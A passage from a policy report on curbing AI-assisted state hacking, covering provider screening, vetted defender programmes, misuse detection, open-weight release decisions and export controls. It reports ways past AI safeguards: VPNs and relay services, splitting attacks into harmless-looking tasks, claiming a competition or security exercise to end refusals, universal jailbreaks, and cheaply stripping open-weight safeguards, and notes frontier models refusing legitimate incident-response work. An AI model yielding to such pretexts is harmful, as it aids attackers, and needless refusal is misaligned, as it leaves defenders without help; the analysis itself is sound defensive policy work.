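The pattern suggests that a listing works best on a company that wants Western customers, lenders or suppliers and can hope to get off the list. Visa bans follow a person to the next company, but little public evidence shows how many people they have driven out of the trade.

#### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to limit the irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 states backed a code of practice for governments. Under the code, governments should oversee their own use of these tools, control exports and hold irresponsible vendors to account.

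The code gives governments a shared standard and makes sanctions easier to coordinate. It is not binding, and neither China nor Israel, home to several leading spyware vendors, was among its first supporters. The process covers commercial hacking tools and services generally, so an AI hacking agent sold to a police force would fit the code's subject matter well, though a general-purpose model would fit much less well.

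The commitment on governments' own use may be the most useful part for AI, because it concerns domestic supply, which export rules don't cover. It can only help in countries that accept it.

#### Where the comparison fails

Phone makers patch the flaws that spyware uses, so a spyware vendor's customers soon need new exploits from it. If sanctions ruin the vendor, its product gradually stops working, whereas downloaded model weights would keep working after their developer went bankrupt.

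Spyware and AI models also have different markets. Spyware vendors sell to perhaps dozens of governments, and banning their products does very little harm to the wider economy. Hospitals, banks and software companies use the same AI models as hackers, so a government that bans a leading model hurts many people who have done nothing wrong. A Chinese developer with a huge home market may also care less about American visas and bank loans than an Israeli start-up does.

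Frontier AI developers are harder to relocate than small spyware firms, which makes them easier to control in that respect. A spyware firm can move its engineers to another country within months, but a frontier developer also needs data centres, chips and a great deal of electricity. The Atlantic Council's argument that vendors will just relocate is therefore more convincing for resellers and makers of hacking tools than for the companies that train the models. But a developer that stays can still open a foreign subsidiary to sell its services, and a copy of the weights can be sent abroad in an afternoon.

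The Atlantic Council recommends tracking the people behind restricted companies as they move between firms, and looking at subsidiaries, resellers and investors together. A newly registered AI company with no record may still have ties to a restricted one, and its founders' previous employers may be better evidence of this than the company's own record.

### The US-China talks

Only Beijing can restrict what Chinese developers give to Chinese hackers, so an agreement between the US and Chinese governments could matter a great deal. China Money Network reports that the two governments agreed to begin discussions on AI after Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. Axios reported in September 2026 that the plan included a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

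President Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain under human control. Voice of America (November 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was also an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this second agreement in a written statement.

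None of this led to any public agreement on hacking. A rule requiring human involvement in military decisions would not necessarily have stopped a campaign such as GTG-1002's, in which people approved the main steps. The incident channel could be more useful. If an American company found Chinese criminals using its models, Washington could pass on the evidence and Beijing might act. But if the suspect were a state contractor, the same message would warn the sponsor that investigators had found the operation.

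In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama made a narrow agreement on hacking, under which neither government would steal trade secrets online to give its companies a commercial advantage. Security companies saw such thefts fall for a while, but American officials later accused China of resuming them. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, and both governments have strong reasons to leave espionage out of an agreement on AI as well.

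## Screening customers and restricting cyber capabilities

Export law seldom stops a hacker from using an ordinary account on a hosted model, so the provider's own rules matter most. Roughly in this order, a provider checks a customer's country, ownership and identity, limits hacking tasks, offers special programmes for defenders, monitors use and, if something goes wrong, bans the customer.

### Country and ownership

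Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in mainland China, and Google's list of places where developers can use Gemini doesn't include it either. These restrictions stop casual users, but RTÉ reports that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

Chinese companies also used Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a ban on organisations controlled through their ownership by a country that Anthropic does not serve. The ban covers any firm more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic's main reason was that even a foreign subsidiary may be unable to resist a Chinese demand to cooperate with intelligence services.

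This rule is wider than BIS's suspended affiliates rule because the parent company does not have to be on the Entity List. It would exclude the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied. OpenAI is tightening its own restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Google is not known to have an ownership rule like Anthropic's.

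The 50 per cent test would miss many hacking contractors, because it counts only shares that companies hold. If a Chinese engineer personally owns a firm in Singapore, the firm has no Chinese parent company and passes the test. Anthropic could still exclude it for being under Chinese control, but only after finding out whom the engineer works for.

Chinese developers have no reason to turn away Chinese customers. Alibaba's cloud business requires customers in mainland China to register under their real names, but this mainly helps the Chinese authorities.

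### Proof of identity

Most Anthropic customers never have to show identification. According to the company's *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks for proof of identity only for certain capabilities and during some safety checks. Customers then have to photograph a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

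OpenAI runs a similar check on organisations that want to use some of its models through the API. Individuals who want fewer restrictions on security work must pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like the ones banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key to sign in, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

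ID checks make it expensive to open hundreds of accounts, but they are much weaker against a single well-prepared operator, since an intelligence service can issue a genuine passport in a false name. They also don't reveal a person's employer.

### Limits on hacking tasks

Anthropic's general models block most security work beyond routine tasks such as reviewing code, patching known flaws and sorting alerts. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that when Fable 5 launched in June, it passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

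OpenAI restricts hacking requests with filters around the model and with training that makes the model itself refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test with advanced hacking requests, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with the filters on and 2.0 per cent with the filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 per cent. Nearly all of the general model's refusals in this test therefore came from its training.

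The test counted how often a model responded to openly risky requests. State hackers often disguise their requests, as GTG-1002 did by splitting its attack into harmless-looking tasks. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini refused to help a China-linked hacker, then helped after the hacker claimed to be in a hacking competition.

### Vetted access for defenders

Blocking these tasks also hinders the people who protect networks, so Anthropic and OpenAI relax the limits for applicants they have checked.

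In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Mythos Preview to an initial group of eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these new partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

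On 6 October, Anthropic opened its strongest models to many more security teams through a three-tier programme and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier. OpenAI's trusted access programme, now part of a product line called Daybreak, has two tiers. The table combines the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with those on OpenAI's help pages.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main proof | What it allows |
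|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Accreditation, certified testers or evidence of past work; staff background checks | Writing exploits and authorised break-in tests |
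| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | High-risk tests on systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check, planned defensive use | Fewer refusals, mostly on older general models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger checks and a separate approval | Models trained for hacking tasks, fewer refusals on the newest general models |

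At the lowest tier, OpenAI keeps the normal limits on its newest models for most Blue users, while Anthropic includes Mythos in every tier and adjusts what it will do. An independent researcher can now apply for Mythos with a passport, a selfie and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. With this change, made in October, Anthropic accepts more risk to reach more defenders. Six weeks earlier, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) had argued that direct access to a model carries the most risk, and that giving customers only finished results, such as a patch, is much safer.

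Both companies also restrict what approved customers can pass on. OpenAI forbids them to resell access or build it into products for others. Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for clients if the firms' own staff operate the model and the clients see only the finished result.

When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, it also limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu published the weights two weeks later under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The screening therefore delayed a hacking unit by two weeks at most.

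Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have no publicly known comparable programme. Such a programme would have little to unlock at Moonshot and DeepSeek, because their models' safeguards are already weak. Google gave selected organisations an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini, in 2025, but Google is not known to have a tiered system like those of its two American rivals.

#### What the defenders found

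In May, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Fixing flaws in open-source software, often the work of volunteers, has been much slower. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12 per cent.

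Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious its findings are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches while its detailed ledger showed only 202.

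Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, became freely downloadable less than five months after the project began. Around then, the higher count of open-source patches was only 421, though partners had fixed many more flaws in their own products. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough.

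OpenAI's results are harder to check because it has not named most of the affected software. It reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine, and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. Lists of unpatched flaws are valuable targets, because a state that stole one would not need the model to find the flaws.

### Why most alarms are false

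After approving a customer, a provider can monitor their use for signs of hacking. Because state hackers are rare among its customers, even an accurate detector will flag mostly innocent people.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 100 are state-linked. Its detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

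- State-linked accounts flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Innocent accounts flagged: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are right: 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8 per cent

If the provider banned everyone the detector flagged, it would ban about eleven innocent customers for every hacker. A second check helps. Suppose an analyst reviews each flagged account, confirms 80 per cent of the hackers and mistakes 5 per cent of the innocent customers for hackers.

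| | After the detector | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers flagged | 90 | 72 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 59% |
| Hackers missed | 10 | 28 |

The second check spares 950 innocent customers but lets 18 more hackers through. Its accuracy depends on the analyst using different evidence from the detector. If both checks look only at what the customer asked the model, an honest penetration tester who looks like a hacker to the detector will probably look like one to the analyst too. If the analyst wrongly confirmed half of the flags on innocent customers, only about 13 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. Payment records, company ownership and network addresses are therefore more useful in the second check than another look at the same prompts.

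The false alarms also fall on a small group. If 10,000 of the provider's customers are security researchers and nearly all the false alarms concern them, the detector will flag about one researcher in ten, even though it flags only one innocent customer in a thousand overall.

A researcher who wrongly loses access to a model could plausibly be set back by weeks. Jared Atkinson, of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort, though OpenAI published his endorsement to promote the model. Researchers had complained about Fable's restrictions even before Anthropic tightened them in June, according to Recorded Future's *The Shift*. Anthropic aims to review applications for its Red Team tier within two weeks, but reviews are currently taking longer. A provider can reduce the harm from such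 errors by blocking only hacking tasks while it investigates, and banning the customer only after confirming misuse.

Monitoring can also reveal activity beyond the flagged request. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and those reports showed OpenAI how large the effort was.

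This kind of discovery depends on keeping records. Anthropic requires members of its vetted programme to let it retain their data, but exempts some organisations. Investigators may have much less to examine for those customers after an attack.

### Bans and the grey market

A provider can close an account, but its user may return through a reseller. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about "relay services", which connect Chinese developers to foreign models. According to the South China Morning Post's *Leaks and backdoors*, the ministry said some services were legitimate, but others stored customers' data insecurely, secretly substituted cheaper models or installed backdoors on customers' devices.

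The warning confirms that the trade is large enough to worry Beijing. The ministry was concerned about the security of Chinese users' data and advised them to use authorised platforms. A hacking contractor has the same worry, because a relay's operator may be able to read the contractor's prompts and learn its targets. Contractors with secret clients may therefore prefer to use a front company or a private copy of an open-weight model, even if relay access is cheaper.

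A relay also makes monitoring harder, because many customers' requests arrive through a single account. The provider may notice that the account seems to be in use around the clock for unrelated projects, but closing it also cuts off customers who have done nothing harmful.

Programmes for vetted customers make it harder to resell or steal access. Members of Anthropic's Defense tier must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys at all. The extortionists whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks, so a seven-day limit would have interrupted them. Ordinary customers' keys can still last much longer.

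OpenAI's published terms also make a customer liable, without the usual cap, for claims that result when someone misuses the customer's approved credentials. This gives an established company a strong reason to guard its access, but it would do little to deter a front company with no assets.

### Contractors with a real defensive business

The hardest applicant to screen is a hacking contractor that also does honest security work. Anthropic accepts several kinds of proof for the Red Team tier. For example, a small testing firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. The firm must also attest that it has security controls, including background checks on staff.

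These documents show that a firm is competent, and state contractors usually are. At the wages i-Soon paid in Chengdu, two testers would cost about $33,000 to $53,000 a year. A contractor willing to wait a year could set up a firm abroad that met the formal requirements. Meeting them does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic would still check who owned the firm.

Anthropic's other grounds for refusal suit this case better. In its October guidance, Anthropic said it considers whether someone could divert an applicant's access or force the applicant to share it. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Most of i-Soon's Chengdu contracts were with such clients, so the full list would have revealed what kind of firm it was. A redacted report could hide those names. For an applicant with no public record, a reviewer should therefore ask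 who provides most of its income and where its founders previously worked.

This caution also affects honest firms, since many Western security companies have defence clients. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

### Warning governments and other developers

A banned hacker can move to another provider, so warning other providers may be more useful than the ban itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats. Anthropic has also promised to report malicious activity to the US government. Companies' legal duties to report are much narrower than these commitments.

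| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Would it cover quiet espionage through a hosted account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", mainly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours | Probably not |
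| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights | Without undue delay | Possibly |

California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For a cyberattack to count, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's campaign would probably have met neither condition, since it caused no known deaths and people approved its main steps.

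The European definition is broader. A regulator could argue that the mass theft of personal records meets it by violating fundamental rights, though it would be harder to argue that the theft of a ministry's diplomatic email does.

California does not require companies to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless it leads to death or injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, is stricter and gives companies five days to report a serious security breach involving their models, including the theft of weights.

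## Deciding whether to publish model weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any hacking unit can download a copy on the first day and keep it. The developer can't then revoke access, as a provider can by closing the account of a customer it should not have accepted. The developer should therefore assess the model as such a unit would use it, with its safeguards removed.

Developers can test in advance how dangerous a published model could be. Before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger one to be as capable as possible at hacking and biology, then compared it with models already available. A developer learns more about the danger from a test like this than from counting how often the model refuses requests.

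### Five choices before release

The most cautious choice is to withhold the weights and sell only hosted access, which lets the developer keep its logs and filters and ban users. Users can still get past hosted safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can repair a hosted model after such a discovery, but nobody can repair every copy of a published one. Withholding stops working if a spy steals the weights or a competitor publishes an equally capable model. It also shuts out defenders who can't send their data to an outside company.

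A developer can instead delay the release. Software makers can use the delay to fix flaws, and evaluators may find dangers that the developer missed. But if the release date is fixed, it may arrive before the flaws are repaired, and a repair protects nobody until users install it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median of 19 days between a published Firefox fix and the release that carried it to users. Firefox is one of the better cases, since it downloads updates automatically. Businesses typically take many weeks or months to fix flaws in their software.

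Delaying publication of the weights is more useful if defenders get the model first, because they can use it to search their own software for flaws. The developer then has to decide who counts as a defender, and contractors like i-Soon show how hard that is. Defenders outside the early-access programme get the model no earlier than attackers do.

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is meant to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous skill, so that there is no safeguard to remove. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of small models. The models resisted a good deal of later training on such text, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method is less suited to hacking, because repairing a flaw in a program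 requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. A state hacking unit could also retrain the model on records of its own attacks.

The last choice is to publish the weights with safeguards. This deters casual users and costs the developer little. It fails against anyone determined, because stripping a published model's safeguards costs "a few thousand dollars in compute", according to the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. At i-Soon's wages, that is roughly two or three months' pay for one engineer. A developer can add a separate filter, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, which screens text and images. A hospital might install one to protect its patients, but a hacker would leave it out.

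### How Zhipu released GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights while selected security partners evaluated the model. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) cites NIST as saying the weights became available two weeks later, which puts their release at about 28 August. Blanco confirms they were still unavailable on 18 August.

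Zhipu (Z.ai) said it delayed the release for safety reasons. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying a delay this way. Concordia later published a risk framework with Zhipu, so its praise is not independent, but the delay still set a precedent.

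During the delay, Zhipu showed what the model could do for defenders by launching OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, and offering scans to maintainers of open-source software. It said it had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of these, or 45 per cent, were of medium or high severity.

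The count comes from Zhipu. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the flaws as verified, which matters because raw counts can be misleading. Blanco points out that in the research behind the CyberGym benchmark, 759 crashes yielded only 9 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. "Medium or high" is also a broad category, and many medium flaws would be of little use to an intruder.

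An export official should also ask who saw the list of flaws. Zhipu's partners included two universities and the Chinese security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech. China's reporting rules limit what these partners may tell foreigners about such flaws. No published evidence shows that a partner passed a flaw to a hacking unit. But a programme that gives defenders first use can be trusted only if its members can, and this applies equally to American programmes whose members have intelligence agencies as clients.

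Zhipu described three protections: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training stays with a downloaded copy, and UK AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Zhipu acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people used or changed the published model.

Competitors criticised the release. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors, although they conceded that defenders could benefit too. Both companies sell closed models. Epoch AI, which does not, later used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox in a test. After calling the work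 a security exercise, its researchers got no refusals from any provider, including Zhipu's own service.

The delay was too short to achieve much. Even if Mozilla had published a fix for one of the flaws on the day of the announcement, it would typically have reached Firefox users five days after the weights came out. Zhipu could instead have tied the release to progress on fixing the flaws, for example by waiting until the makers of the most widely used programs had shipped their fixes. But a competitor might then have published first, and a slow software maker could have held up the release for months.

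### What 143 days were worth

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, a model with similar skill at writing exploits became downloadable 143 days later. People with early access to GLM-5.3 had it sooner. If a hacking unit has a private channel to Zhipu, it had the model within 129 days of Anthropic's announcement.

Organisations with good engineers could do a lot in that time. Anthropic's partners found thousands of serious flaws in their own software in the first month. Mozilla made about fourteen months' worth of fixes in 30 days, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug*.

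The longer a fix takes to reach users, the less time a software maker has to produce it before a model's weights are published. Firefox fixes take a median of 19 days to reach users, so Mozilla had until 9 August to publish one that would arrive before GLM-5.3's weights. If a company needs 90 days to install an update, the software's maker had to publish it by 30 May, which left 53 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview to find the flaw and write the fix. A software developer's September warning, *a year to fix security* (jyn.dev), identifies deploying fixes as the hard part that remains.

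Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on six recent Firefox versions, giving it only information that was public when each version came out. The model built an attack on all six, for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported to Mozilla and which was fixed on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed despite around $100,000 of spending.

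A programme that produces thousands of fixes also gives attackers thousands of clues about the flaws being fixed. Once a capable model can be downloaded, users who are slow to install the fixes are worse off. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Without these precautions, much of the value of a five-month head start is lost.

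Lambert doubts that the head start prevented much harm. In early October, Lambert suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because little public harm had followed the release of GLM-5.3. A wave of critical flaws in popular software, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. The wave doesn't settle the matter, since defenders also use AI to find and disclose flaws. But defenders had 143 days to prepare for GLM-5.3, so the limited harm from its release is weak evidence about what would have happened if they had had no time to prepare.

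### The substitution argument

In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. Opponents of such rules argue that hackers would download a Chinese model of almost the same ability instead, so the United States would lose users and influence without becoming any safer. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes the wider economic case that restrictions on American weights would push still more of the world towards Chinese models. Chinese models account for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, and developers have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

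The security argument depends on how far open models trail the frontier on hacking tasks. NIST's evaluators put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined index and finds a longer gap. The House committees reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind. These estimates are all consistent with a gap of several months, which may be wider on long attacks than on single tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged further on its simulated networks, but considered that evidence weaker because it came from fewer tests.

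A gap of that size supports the argument for some American models and undermines it for others. Publishing a model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 gives state hackers little that they couldn't already download, but publishing an American developer's best model gives them several months of progress at once. Officials should therefore compare a proposed release with the best weights already available, and repeat the comparison just before publication, since the result can change within weeks.

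The argument also assumes that state hackers will switch to open-weight models, which they have a financial reason to do. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its network ranges cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Chinese state-affiliated groups already use DeepSeek. But the Russian group GTG-20006 used Claude even though capable open-weight models were free to download, so some hackers evidently think a better or more convenient model is worth the risk of detection. If that group lost access, it would probably switch and do somewhat worse work. Investigators would also lose a way to detect it, because Anthropic discovered the group through its own service and could not have monitored a private copy.

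Finally, the argument treats a delay of several months as worthless, which is its weakest assumption given what Mozilla and others did with Mythos Preview. Just Security itself accepts that export controls can buy time, and objects mainly that they can't determine who leads in AI. That is a sound objection to a strategy for winning the AI race, but the extra time may be enough for someone who only needs to protect a power grid until its operator installs an update.

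### The case for openness

Defenders can use open-weight models for work that closed models refuse to do. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help investigate, but the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Incident responders are especially likely to be refused because they work with malware and stolen passwords, which filters can mistake for an attack. They may also be unable to send a client's confidential files to an outside provider. They can start using a downloaded model without waiting for a company to approve them.

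Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated. Delangue is right that defenders can share what they learn, and a fix to a popular program protects everyone who installs it. But attackers can also reuse their work, and they need only one victim who hasn't updated. Attackers probably have the advantage unless defenders have the staff to act quickly.

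Open weights also make some research possible. UK AISI staff need access to weights for part of their safety work, and a fixed copy lets other scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas a hosted model may change from week to week. The public has also learned more about GLM-5.3's dangers from outside tests than from its developer. Anyone who doubts those results can download the model and check them, which outsiders can't do with Mythos 5.

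The political case for publishing weights is independence. Most governments and universities will never be able to afford to train a frontier model. If they rent one, a foreign government can cut them off, as the United States did to its allies in June 2026, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Days after that order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen, according to Lawfare, and a leading Japanese lab advertised one as free from the risk of export controls. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models.

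This independence has limits. A country that relies on Chinese weights still depends on Chinese developers for the next version, and either superpower could stop its companies from publishing one. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both governments had signalled plans to restrict such models. Even then, the country would keep the version it had, which is much better than losing a hosted service overnight.

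Most of these benefits don't require the best model. City governments, hospitals and many researchers can do a great deal with one that is six months old. Incident responders have a stronger claim to the newest models, because the attackers they face may have them, but vetted access can meet part of that need. The case for publishing weights is therefore strong for models no more capable than those already available, and weaker for a release that would give everyone a new hacking ability.

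### What export controls and the House proposals can do

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if, and only if, they are applied at the right points. Under American law, a control can apply before publication, while the developer still has the only copies, or to the services that people need afterwards.

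BIS would have to narrow the exclusion for published information to require a licence for publication, and it has been reluctant to do that. According to *The open weight paradox*, BIS exempted open-weight models from its 2025 rule because it judged that the benefits of publication "currently" outweighed the risks. The word "currently" left BIS room to decide differently about a more capable model. The essay also warns that courts have treated computer code as protected speech, so the government would need a very strong justification to stop publication. Courts have not settled whether weights, which no person can read as a text, deserve the same protection. BIS also can't require a Chinese developer to seek permission before publishing a model in China.

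After a model's weights are published, officials can still restrict technical help with using it. A hacking unit with a large model may want engineers to install it, adapt it to the unit's work or keep it running. American rules on support for military intelligence already cover some of this help, regardless of who made the model. Such restrictions slow down a small contractor much more than a large service with its own engineers.

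On 20 November 2026, the two House committees made 12 recommendations about Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists five of them:

- start an American open-weight AI initiative;
- set a standard for where companies get their models;
- create an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
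- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

These proposals mainly concern American dependence on Chinese technology. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would not stop a hacking unit in Nanjing from using GLM-5.3. A bill of materials could help an American company find a model with a known weakness, but it would not stop an attacker from running a model on a private server. Systematic evaluation would do more against hackers, because defenders could learn of a dangerous model soon after it appears. The committees also recommend sharing information about threats and strengthening defences, which would help wherever a model came from.

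If the proposed American initiative produces a model good enough to win customers from Zhipu, the PLA can download that model too and pay the same few thousand dollars to strip its safeguards. This adds little danger as long as the model is no better at hacking than the open-weight models already available. The government could check this before each release by evaluating American open-weight models as carefully as the committees want it to evaluate Chinese ones.

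## Limiting chips, rented computing and the copying of outputs

If a government cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model, it can still try to make the developer's next one harder to build. Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and they can save time and money by training on the outputs of a rival's model. The United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, but it has mostly left AI companies to deal with the copying of outputs.

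### The rule on rented computing

American export law has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, but it long allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips in other countries. Wiley traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which put rented computing capacity outside the Export Administration Regulations.

The rule that removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026 also closes much of the gap. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews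 applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show to users.

The restrictions on AI chip sales can apply to data centres in any country. They are meant to cover, for example, a site in Norway with a large Chinese tenant. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes them as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

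#### The unit

BIS began using total processing performance (TPP) in October 2023. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, its original controls had left China with access to chips that were nearly as good for training. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

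An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed the threshold.

Nvidia's data sheets often list a speed twice as high as the one the regulation counts. The higher figure applies only when the chip can skip many calculations involving zeros. A compliance lead who used it would wrongly put the threshold at about 380 H100s.

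#### What a supplier has to know

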